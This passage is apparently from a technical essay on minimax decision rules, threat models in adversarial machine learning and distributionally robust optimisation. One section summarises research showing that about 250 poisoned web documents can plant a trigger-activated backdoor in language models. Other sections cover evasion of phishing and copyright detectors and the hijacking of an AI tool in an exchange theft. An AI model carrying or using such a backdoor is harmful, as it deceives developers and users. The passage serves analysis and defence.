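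Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that maximin's advantage in such games generally survives small changes to the payoffs. They also prove that maximin beats every equilibrium for both players in a non-negligible share of games whenever both sides have at least two options and one has at least three. With two options each, as in the game between the filters and the spam, maximin can never beat every equilibrium for both players. Across all symmetric three-option games like the one in the table, neither maximin nor equilibrium play does better overall.

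Someone who knows that the other player will choose z can get 7 instead of 6 by choosing x, so the result does not show that an individual should use maximin against an opponent whose choice is fixed. The two maximin players do well because neither takes advantage of the other. Even if one does, some of the benefit can remain, since a maximin player who meets someone playing x gets 8.

A player who must commit first, like a learner deploying a model, has a better reason to choose z in this game. The other player would answer x or y with y, and z with x, so the first player would get 2 from x, 5 from y and 8 from z. An expected-utility maximiser who foresees these replies chooses z, as the maximin player does, but expects 8 from it, twice the guaranteed payoff.

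## How close real attackers come to the worst case

The minimax rule suits a learner facing an observing attacker only if the attacker finds and uses the most damaging distribution within his budget. Experiments have shown that attackers could do serious harm with surprisingly small budgets. In recorded attacks, though, people mostly use cheap methods, some decades old, and often don't target the model itself.

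### A few hundred documents

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents there that give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the same percentage means more planted documents, which makes the attack seem harder.

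Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and twice that amount. To create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

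The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. A budget of 0.1% would have allowed about 155,000 documents for the largest model. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later fine-tuning of an existing model, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A designer should therefore set the attack budget for poisoning as a number of documents, which can be small, instead of a percentage.

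The experiment does not show what the worst 250 documents would do. The team chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because gibberish is easy to measure during training, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that models get before release. In a related experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Even the largest model tested is small by current standards.

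A poisoner moves first, so the developer can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards, although ordinary tests can miss a backdoor that activates only when someone types the trigger. Once the model is in use, the attacker moves after the developer. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks do far worse against attackers who adapt.

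### The methods attackers use

Gilmer and colleagues thought that most research on defending against adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err, had little to do with security. The usual rule in this research, as in adversarial training, allows only small changes to an image, often too small to notice. Few real attackers have to obey that rule. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get it past an automatic copyright detector, but he can crop the picture because viewers who want to see the match will tolerate it. Gilmer and colleagues made an exception for some older work on spam and malicious software, which considered more realistic attackers.

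In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved computing a gradient, the slope of the loss that the attacking program in adversarial training follows. They also obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that have been around for decades.

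This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. An attack that fully succeeded would have made the detector confident that the page was genuine, so the page would not be among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove attackers never compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intruders, also reports no concrete evidence of a real case, but relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim.

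A 2021 contest suggests why attackers might not bother with gradients. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on what they knew about phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third team's approach. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in money and none that counted people's time.

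Commercial systems can also be harder to attack than the models in research papers. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, the first of which block large-scale probing, and its response is delayed, so a spammer may not learn what gave him away. Attackers can reportedly fool image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries, even without access to their inner workings. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks work less well on commercial cloud services and attributes the gap to common mistakes in the research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) lists reasons to discount published cases of "real-world" attacks, such as that academics staged the attack without malice or that it would not have served a real attacker's goals.

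Most of this evidence dates from before AI agents could do a day or more of skilled software work on their own. Attackers may have avoided more elaborate methods because of the effort involved, and those methods may now take much less effort.

### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, mostly in security-sensitive fields. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations named poisoning and two named adversarial examples. One analyst worried more about malicious software and spear-phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person), and thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

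Two years later Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Two of the five cases concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In another case, a partner's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Such employees have access to the data and a grievance, but they are unlikely to work out which wrong labels would do the most damage.

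A larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access and compared their answers with what researchers usually assume.

| What the attacker has | Common assumption in research | Respondents whose systems fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data he can alter | 10–30% of the total (13 of 16 poisoning papers) | under 10.7% |
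| Queries to a model he cannot see inside | 100 to 1,000 (8 of 11 papers) | 4.8% |
| The model itself and its inputs | Full access | 4.1% |

For the first row, Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data that came from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Just over half of respondents allowed either no queries (36.5%) or any number (15.5%). The last row fits the view of Rios Insua and colleagues that attackers with perfect knowledge are very rare.

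Researchers had given attackers an unrealistically large share of the training data, but the poisoning experiments suggest that a tiny fraction can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. About 20% of respondents used public sources for some of their training data, though for less than 10% of it. That low share alone may not make their systems safe.

Surveys can count only the attacks that people notice. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. It cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common types of attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer survey, but its 12 respondents are too few to update these figures.

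### Attacks missing from the set

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (The Record, November 2026). Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

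These attackers were patient, hostile and well informed, as the worst case requires. But a designer who trains a model to withstand altered inputs uses an uncertainty set made up only of altered inputs. However large the alterations it allows, that set does not include attacks made through a job interview. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise found that attackers have methods other than crafting inputs.

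An uncertainty set can therefore omit an attack that someone makes and include attacks that nobody will make. Suppose a broadcaster must choose between two copyright detectors, and all the pirates crop their pictures. The table gives invented figures for the share of pirated streams each detector would miss.

| | Invisible pixel changes | Cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 10% | 70% |
| Detector D | 80% | 20% |

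If the broadcaster's set contains only pixel changes, the minimax rule picks C with a guarantee that C will miss at most 10% of streams, but C misses 70%. Adding cropping to the set corrects the guarantee to 70%, but the rule still picks C because D's worst case is 80%. If the broadcaster also removes the pixel changes that no pirate uses, the rule picks D, which would miss only 20%.

Assigning probabilities to attacks can correct for an unlikely one, as it did for attackers of unknown strength. D has the lower expected loss as long as the probability of pixel changes is below about 42%. But the broadcaster can't assign a probability to an attack it never thought of.

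The broadcaster should still hesitate before removing pixel changes from the set. Pirates crop because cropping works, and if D blocked cropped streams, some pirates might turn to pixel changes, which get past D 80% of the time. The evidence that real attackers use old tricks calls for similar caution. Much of it comes from a time when few organisations protected their models, so it is a poor guide to what attackers would do to a system that the old tricks could not beat.

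### Treating an attacker as a frequency

A broadcaster would be treating pirates as if they were nature if it counted past attacks and expected the same mix whichever detector it ran. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticised American counter-terrorism for a similar mistake. Probabilistic risk assessment began as a way to estimate the risk of accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. The Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage it would do.

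Brown and Cox gave an invented example of how records can mislead. The defender has counts of two types of attack, but does not know that only some attackers are highly trained.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, all attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Successes, elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Successes, ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

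B is about twice as likely to succeed as A for both kinds of attacker, but it looks less dangerous in the totals because the less capable attackers made nearly all the attempts at B. The defender relies on the totals and strengthens the defences against A, so the attackers switch to B. If they all switch, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%.

Publishing an estimate of which attacks are most likely can also change how likely they are, whereas an earthquake forecast has no effect on earthquakes. Attackers who learn the ranking may avoid the attacks at the top, which would make it wrong. Others, unsure of what would work, may trust the ranking and choose the top attack, in which case any ranking would come true.

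Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one attack, or to 200,000 for both. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the attack more likely to succeed will defend only against B. But the attacker may investigate first and choose A if he discovers that B would fail. The table gives the resulting expected deaths, assuming that an attacker who finds that both would succeed chooses A.

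| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend minimising the largest expected loss over all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. In this table, that means defending against both. A defender who maximises expected utility may well do the same. If the attacker will learn either nothing or everything, defending against both is better once the probability that the attacker learns everything exceeds about 23%. The error was leaving out what the attacker might learn, and a defender can correct it without adopting a worst-case rule.

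Ezell and colleagues made a similar point in 2010 in defense of probabilistic risk assessment. They wrote that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards in this respect. In a letter replying to Brown and Cox, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work for terrorism risk as a whole. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that a single counterexample refutes a general claim.

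Ezell is right that an analyst who does not know what the attacker knows can still assign probabilities to the possibilities. Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible. But their counterexamples do succeed against the formula when it uses one probability of attack regardless of what the attacker might learn or how the defender prepares. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) cites Brown and Cox on the limits of conventional risk analysis and offers adversarial risk analysis as the remedy.

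The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can estimate these probabilities well. Brown and Cox, citing research by Philip Tetlock, claim that experts' forecasts of what foreign states, combatants and political leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. If experts are that bad at predicting attackers, a defender has good reason to distrust their probabilities. But to use the minimax rule, the defender needs a list of what attackers might do, and would probably have to get it from the same experts.

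## Treating nature as an opponent

A spammer may be greedy, lazy or badly informed, but the owner of a filter can try to guess what he will do. Abraham Wald, who brought the minimax rule into statistics, knew that most statistical problems have no such opponent. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) quotes him writing in 1950 that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the statistician's expected loss. But because the statistician does not know what nature has chosen, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature did wish to maximize that loss.

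Wald offered little else in the rule's defence. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, recalls that Wald put the rule forward without any motivation and remarked only that it might appeal to some people. Wald focused mostly on the mathematics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proved new theorems about two-person zero-sum games and used them to show that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. The rule can't be followed unless a solution exists, but this result gives no reason to follow it.

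### Why "unknown" does not mean "worst"

Wald's argument starts from ignorance of nature's choice. If that ignorance makes it reasonable to behave as if nature wanted a high loss, it should be equally reasonable to behave as if nature wanted a low one. In the two-filter example, a nature that wanted a low loss would send stock phrases to filter A, for a loss of 10, and links to filter B, for a loss of 20, so the owner would install A.

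Several other rules need only the table of losses. One uses regret, which is the owner's loss minus the loss the better filter would have given under the same distribution.

| What the owner minimises | Filter A | Filter B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 40 | 30 | B |
| Smallest loss | 10 | 20 | A |
| Average of the two losses | 25 | 25 | Either |
| Largest regret | 20 | 20 | Either |

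The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives weight $\alpha$ to the worst outcome and $1-\alpha$ to the best. Under this rule, A's score is $10 + 30\alpha$ and B's is $20 + 10\alpha$, so an owner whose $\alpha$ is below one half installs A.

All these owners know equally little about the mail, so ignorance alone allows the worst-case rule but gives no reason to prefer it to the other rules. Wald more or less concedes this with his "perhaps". Milnor compared rules of this kind by their axioms, which is a better way to argue for one, because an axiom at least shows what the chooser cares about.

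### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, describes the scientist as playing against disorder and uses two devils to distinguish an enemy from nature. The Manichaean devil is determined to win, so he keeps his policy secret and changes it if people begin to discover it. The Augustinian devil is only the measure of people's own weakness. Uncovering him may take all their resources, but afterwards he will not change his policy "with the mere intention of confounding us further". Spammers are opponents of the Manichaean kind, while dying camera pixels are Augustinian.

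Wiener thought that nature was Augustinian and that this affects how people should work. An alert opponent will take advantage of any mistake a chess player makes, so the player's worst moments govern his results. A research physicist can repeat a failed experiment next week, and nature will not have learned his methods, so his best moments matter more than his worst.

But Wiener's physicist "has all the time in the world", unlike a hospital that has to install a model on Monday. Wiener's contrast is a good reason to study nature and trust the findings, but it is less help to someone who must act once, before any study, with no chance to correct the result. In that case nature, Wiener's Augustinian devil, is not yet understood, and Wald could reply that he had this case in mind.

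### Savage's ladder

Leonard Savage, who had worked with Wald in a wartime research group, thought that an individual was never really in that position. According to Giocoli, Savage argued in a 1951 review of Wald's book that a single person always has some beliefs about the unknown facts, and can use those beliefs as probabilities to maximise expected utility.

In the 1954 book, Savage imagines being offered a five-dollar bet, at even money, that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. He says that if Wald's school would refuse to give any event a probability, it would refuse to give one to this event. Under Savage's preferred version of the minimax rule, one would then toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet. Savage expected his readers to consider a bet against obsolescence a very sound investment, and such a bet would have won.

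Savage preferred the version of the minimax rule that minimises the largest regret, though he disliked the word "regret" and used "loss" instead, calling an ordinary loss "negative income". Wald always stated the rule for ordinary losses, and Savage thought that version untenable because it can make evidence worthless. His example is a person who owns a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it brings a benefit of 1 if it is sound and an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 if it is not. The example can be extended with a free test that, using invented figures, passes every sound ladder and 1% of defective ones.

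| Policy | Loss if defective | Loss if sound | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the ladder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Use the ladder | 10 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Do what the test indicates | 1.09 | −1 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

A person who minimises the largest loss throws the ladder away even after it passes the test, because doing so keeps the largest loss at 1 rather than 1.09. A more accurate test would not help unless it caught every defective ladder. A person who minimises the largest regret follows the test. So does an expected-utility maximiser, unless they were already more than about 96% sure that the ladder was defective.

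The same fault could affect the COVID-19 detector, which was trained for the worst of four hospitals. Suppose one hospital's scanner is so poor that no model can get a loss below 50 there. One model has a loss of 50 at that hospital and 30 at each of the other three, and another has a loss of 51 there and 10 at each of the others. The minimax rule selects the first model, whose loss is 1 lower at the hospital with the poor scanner but 20 higher at each of the others. Subtracting the best achievable loss at each hospital before taking the worst case reverses the choice, since the largest regret is 20 for the first model and 1 for the second.

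Minimising regret also has a fault, because options nobody chooses can affect the decision. The owner who minimises regret is indifferent between filters A and B, but the offer of a third filter can break the tie even if the owner doesn't buy it and learns nothing new about the mail. If the third filter has losses of 45 under distribution 1 and 5 under distribution 2, A's regret under distribution 2 rises from 20 to 35, and the owner chooses B. If its losses are 0 and 60 instead, B's regret under distribution 1 rises to 30, and the owner chooses A.

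Savage complained that people said the minimax rule assumes a nature "malevolently opposed to the interests of the deciding person", and he blamed this on their confusing regret with ordinary loss. He was right that the regret rule is much less pessimistic, as the ladder shows. But it still judges each option by its worst case, even though nobody is choosing that case. In the bet on engines, the coin toss is a best reply to an opponent who sets the probability of obsolescence at one half, which makes the bettor's expected regret highest. That opponent is still fictitious, even though it aims to maximize the bettor's regret rather than the money lost.

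### A compromise between people who disagree

Savage nevertheless spent much of his book defending the rule. One of his defences concerns vague beliefs. He imagines someone urging him to abandon the minimax act for another that, by his own probabilities, has a much smaller expected loss. He says he might answer that he does not know his own mind well enough to rely on those probabilities, but is perfectly confident that his loss from the minimax act cannot exceed a certain amount, which he can tolerate.

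As Savage says, this defence works only when the guaranteed maximum loss is small and the alternatives could go badly wrong. He thought such cases were common because a cheap observation can often reduce that maximum. The defence does not apply to the two filters, where the owner who follows the minimax rule gives up a likely loss of 13 for a guarantee of losing no more than 30. Economists later derived maxmin expected utility, a worst-case rule for people with vague beliefs, from axioms about preference.

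Savage's other defence concerns a group that has to act together, like a jury, whose members want the same outcome but hold different beliefs. Each member can use their own probabilities to calculate how much worse a proposed act is than the act they think best. The group minimax rule picks the act for which the largest of these personal losses is smallest. The worst case is taken over beliefs that members actually hold, so this defence doesn't assume an opponent or ignorance.

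His illustration is a bet that Peter and Paul must make together on which side won a vote. Peter is sure that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is sure that 55% voted against. They may first look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots, and under the group rule they then bet on whichever side has a majority in the sample. This plan suits both men without either changing his mind, because each expects the sample to prove him right and puts the chance that it will mislead them at only about 0.0008. Without the sample, they could only have tossed a coin.

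When they count the ballots, one of them, still sure of his opinion, will believe that an improbable accident has lost them the bet, and he will want to break the agreement. Savage considered this a serious objection, especially where nobody has actually consulted the members of the group. He also called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because it ignores how many people hold each opinion. Suppose ten engineers think that distribution 2 has a probability of 0.1, and an eleventh thinks it is 0.9. The eleventh engineer rates filter A 16 worse than B, and each of the ten rates B 16 worse than A. The group minimax rule treats the filters as equally good. Averaging the personal losses, which Savage mentioned as a possible democratic alternative, gives about 1.5 for A and 14.5 for B.

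Someone also has to decide whose opinions count. Savage pictured a scientist who allows for every view that colleagues would consider reasonable and leaves out those they would call absurd or superstitious. That is a sensible way to write a paper for a divided field, and it may be his best case for minimax. But it requires judging which beliefs are credible, which minimax was supposed to avoid.

Savage lost faith in the programme soon afterwards. In his 1958 lecture *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, he described minimax theory as an attempt to remove almost every judgment from statistics except value judgments, and said that few people would claim more than "the formal appearance of success". By 1961 he was calling it "an acknowledged failure" (quoted in Giocoli). In the preface to the 1972 edition of his book, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of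 the school that Wald belonged to, and said that only Freud could explain how his promise to justify such devices had stayed in the manuscript through so many revisions.

Part of what failed was Savage's larger project. Giocoli explains that Savage hoped to use the minimax rule to rebuild the standard methods of statistics as rules for action, and then to replace it with expected utility wherever beliefs were definite enough. He partly succeeded with estimates of a single number but found no use in decisions for the intervals that statisticians put around them. This failure is a problem for a general theory of statistics, but it does not show that the minimax rule is a bad choice in every case. The rule's effect on an ordinary estimate is more damaging evidence against it.

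### The belief behind a minimax estimate

A prior is a probability distribution over the unknown facts before the data arrive, and a Bayes rule is a decision rule that minimises the average expected loss under some prior. Wald proved in 1947 that, under broad conditions, for any decision rule there is a Bayes rule whose expected loss is no higher, whatever the facts are. He also showed that minimax rules are usually Bayes rules. Wald insisted that these priors were only mathematical tools and that he was not assuming that any such distribution existed.

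The prior that corresponds to a minimax rule is the least favourable one, for which the best rule's expected loss is highest. In the lecture slides *Minimax Procedures*, Kempthorne (2016) finds this prior through a game in which nature chooses a prior first, and the statistician sees it and replies with the best rule for it. For the two filters, the least favourable prior is the even split, under which both have an expected loss of 25.

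One of Kempthorne's examples is estimating a proportion, such as the share of patients who respond to a drug. The drug works for $X$ of $n$ patients, and the penalty is the square of the error. The usual estimate is the sample mean, $X/n$. The minimax estimate is

$$\frac{X + \sqrt{n}/2}{n + \sqrt{n}},$$

which is the Bayes estimate for a prior called Beta($\sqrt{n}/2$, $\sqrt{n}/2$). This prior has the same effect as adding $\sqrt{n}$ imaginary patients to the trial, half of whom responded. With 100 real patients, the prior is Beta(5, 5) and the estimate is $(X+5)/110$.

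The imaginary patients pull the estimate towards one half. If the true proportion is 0.1, the estimate averages $15/110$, or about 0.136. The square of this bias is 0.0013, and random variation adds 0.0007. If the true proportion is 0.5, there is no bias, but random variation is 0.0021. The total is the same for every true proportion.

| True proportion | Expected squared error, minimax | Expected squared error, sample mean |
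|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 |
| 0.3 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 0.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |

The estimate is minimax because its error is constant. An estimate with a lower worst case would have an error below 0.0021 for every true proportion, so its average error under Beta(5, 5) would also be lower. But this estimate is the Bayes estimate for that prior, so no other estimate has a lower average error.

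The minimax estimate is better than the sample mean when the true proportion lies between about 0.29 and 0.71, and worse elsewhere. Whether to use it depends on where the proportion is likely to be. A doctor who knows that drugs of this type help about one patient in ten should not use it. Savage's defence from vagueness has some force here, because the difference in error is harmless for many purposes. The minimax estimate's expected squared error of 0.0021 means a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 3 for the sample mean at a true proportion of 0.1.

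The way the prior changes with the size of the trial is harder to defend. A statistician planning for 100 patients acts as if the true proportion were almost certainly between about 0.2 and 0.8. If a sponsor then pays for 10,000 patients, the prior becomes Beta(50, 50), and before treating anyone, the same statistician acts as if the proportion were almost certainly between about 0.4 and 0.6. The range in which the minimax estimate does better than the sample mean shrinks to about 0.43 to 0.57. Even at 0.5, its expected squared error is only 2% lower than the sample mean's, and at 0.1 it is 2.7 times the sample mean's.

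An opponent who knew the size of the trial and could set the proportion would have good reason to behave like this. Proportions near one half are the hardest to estimate, and a larger sample leaves more room to exploit a statistician who expects anything else. But the share of patients who respond to a drug does not depend on how many the hospital recruits.

The least favourable prior, and so the implied belief about the drug, also depends on how the statistician penalises errors. If the statistician divides the squared error by $\theta(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the true proportion, errors count for more when $\theta$ is near 0 or 1, and the sample mean becomes the minimax estimate. Kempthorne shows that the least favourable prior is then uniform, with every proportion equally likely.

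The estimate and the accuracy lost when the true proportion is 0.1 are the same even if, as Wald could reply, a minimax statistician believes none of these priors and the equivalence is only mathematical. Switching to Savage's regret does not change the estimate either, because someone who knew the true proportion would have no error, which makes the regret equal to the loss.

### Learning the frequencies

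If nature does not respond to the learner, the learner may be able to estimate how often each condition occurs. Herbert Robbins showed in 1951 how much this can help, even when the learner is never told the right answers. In his example, a learner faces many separate problems of the same form. In each, the truth is either +1 or −1, and the learner sees one measurement, which is the truth plus random error with a variance of 1. The learner must guess the sign, and all wrong guesses count equally.

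The minimax rule guesses +1 when the measurement is above zero and −1 when it is below. It is wrong 15.9% of the time, whichever sign is correct. A learner who knows that only 10% of the cases are +1 should demand stronger evidence before guessing +1. The best cut-off is half the natural logarithm of $0.9/0.1$, or about 1.1, and it reduces the error rate to 7.0%.

| Share of cases that are +1 | Errors, minimax rule | Errors, share known |
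|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 30% | 15.9% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 15.9% | 1.0% |

Robbins's learner does not know the share $s of cases that are +1 but can estimate it. The measurements average about $s - (1-s) = 2s - 1$, so adding 1 to their average and dividing by 2 gives an estimate of $s$. With 1,000 cases and a true share of 10%, this estimate is typically within about 2 percentage points. A learner who estimates 8% or 12% still has an error rate of about 7.1%.

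In Robbins's problem, the signs can be any fixed list and need not come from a random process, because the learner needs only the share of each sign. Estimating that share carries little risk. The worst case is an even split, where there is nothing to gain. With 1,000 cases, estimating the share then raises the error rate by only about 0.02 percentage points above the minimax rule's 15.9%. A learner who avoids this small increase by insisting on the lowest possible worst case forgoes a reduction of nearly nine percentage points in the error rate when the share is 10%.

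Equal costs matter in this example. With the cut-off at 1.1, the learner misses 54% of the +1 cases. If +1 meant cancer, no hospital would accept that. The hospital should give missed cancers a higher cost and recalculate the cut-off. The share is still useful in that calculation.

The usual reply is that frequencies may change. Suppose the learner estimates a share of 10%, fixes the cut-off at 1.1, and stops checking. If the share rises above about 27%, the fixed cut-off does worse than the minimax rule, and at 50% its error rate is 28%. This is a real danger for a model that nobody updates. Robbins's learner avoids it by estimating the share from the same cases it must decide, so a change between batches does no harm. A change is dangerous when it happens too fast to show up in the batch, or when the learner must decide each case on arrival.

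The measurements may also change. Suppose a new scanner adds 0.5 to every measurement while the true share stays at 10%. Robbins's learner then estimates the share at 35% and has an error rate of 20%. The minimax rule does worse, with an error rate of 28%. This exceeds its guarantee of 15.9% because the uncertainty set included only changes in the share, and the guarantee assumed that the measurements stayed centred on +1 and −1. If the scanner subtracts 0.5 instead, the minimax rule does slightly better than Robbins's learner, with an error rate of 9% compared with 10%.

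Robbins's method cannot help a learner who faces a single decision with no parallel cases. That learner has only their own beliefs to rely on, however vague, and Savage's question is then whether the guaranteed maximum is small enough to accept without consulting those beliefs.

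## Attack budgets and confidence sets in distributionally robust learning

Robbins's learner used data to estimate how often each condition occurs. A more cautious learner can use data to narrow the set of distributions it prepares for. Distributionally robust optimisation does this by limiting the worst case to distributions within a certain distance (the radius) of a reference distribution, usually that of the observed data. Kuhn and colleagues say the approach is commonly credited to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

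They describe the opponent in the formula as a fictitious adversary that moves second and adapts the distribution to the learner's choice. In the newsvendor problem, demand for newspapers doesn't depend on how many the newsvendor ordered, but the formula would be the same if it did.

### A set that shrinks and a set that does not

Suppose the owner of the two filters has watched the mail for $n$ weeks without seeing distribution 2 (mostly links). If the weeks are independent and distribution 2 has the same probability $p$ each week, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The owner can then rule out any $p$ above $1-\eta^{1/n}$ with confidence $1-\eta$. The remaining values form a confidence set, and the minimax rule can take its worst case over that set. Filter B's worst case is always 30, because $p = 0$ is never ruled out.

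| Uncertainty set | Largest $p$ | Worst case, A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks, 95% confidence | 0.63 | 28.9 | A |
| 3 weeks, 99% confidence | 0.78 | 33.5 | B |
| 20 weeks, 99% confidence | 0.21 | 16.2 | A |
| Attack budget, any number of weeks | 1 | 40 | B |

A spammer who can see the filter can send links next week, no matter how long he has gone without sending any. His attack budget therefore stays the same while the confidence set shrinks, and after 20 weeks the two sets lead to different filters. The formula is the same in all four rows, so the owner cannot use it to choose between the sets.

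### Moving each input or the whole distribution

A linear classifier shows how close the two readings can come. Let $y$ be the correct label, 1 or −1, and let the classifier multiply the features $x$ by weights $w$. The margin $m = y\,w^{\top}x$ is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who can shift each input by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ does most harm by pushing it straight against the weights, which lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. With logistic loss, a standard loss that falls smoothly as the margin rises, adversarial training minimises

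$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-(m_i-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert)}\right).$$

Now let the whole distribution move instead. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. If the labels stay fixed and the inputs can go anywhere, the largest average loss within a Wasserstein distance of $\rho$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right)+\rho\lVert w\rVert.$$

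This is a special case of a result by Kuhn and colleagues, who show that the worst case adds at most the radius times the steepest slope of the loss, and exactly that much when the loss is convex and the inputs are unrestricted.

With the same weights and radius, the attacker and the Wasserstein set can give very different worst cases. If every margin is 2, the weights have length 1, and $\varepsilon = \rho = 0.5$, the ordinary logistic loss is 0.13. The attacker raises it to 0.20, and the Wasserstein worst case is 0.63. The Wasserstein radius limits only the average distance that inputs move, so it allows a distribution in which one input in 1,000 moves 500 units and the rest stay where they are. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that the worst case in such a set is infinite for any loss that grows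 faster than linearly, which includes squared error.

The two formulas also differ in whether they limit the weights. If every training example is further than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary between the classes, doubling the weights lowers the adversarial loss, so the weights can grow without bound. The term $\rho\lVert w\rVert$ in the other formula prevents this.

Despite these differences, adversarial training is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, as Staib and Jegelka showed in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017). The distance between distributions must be measured by the furthest that any input moves, instead of the average. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) repeats the point in terms of distribution shift, which it attributes to an adversary who alters future data.

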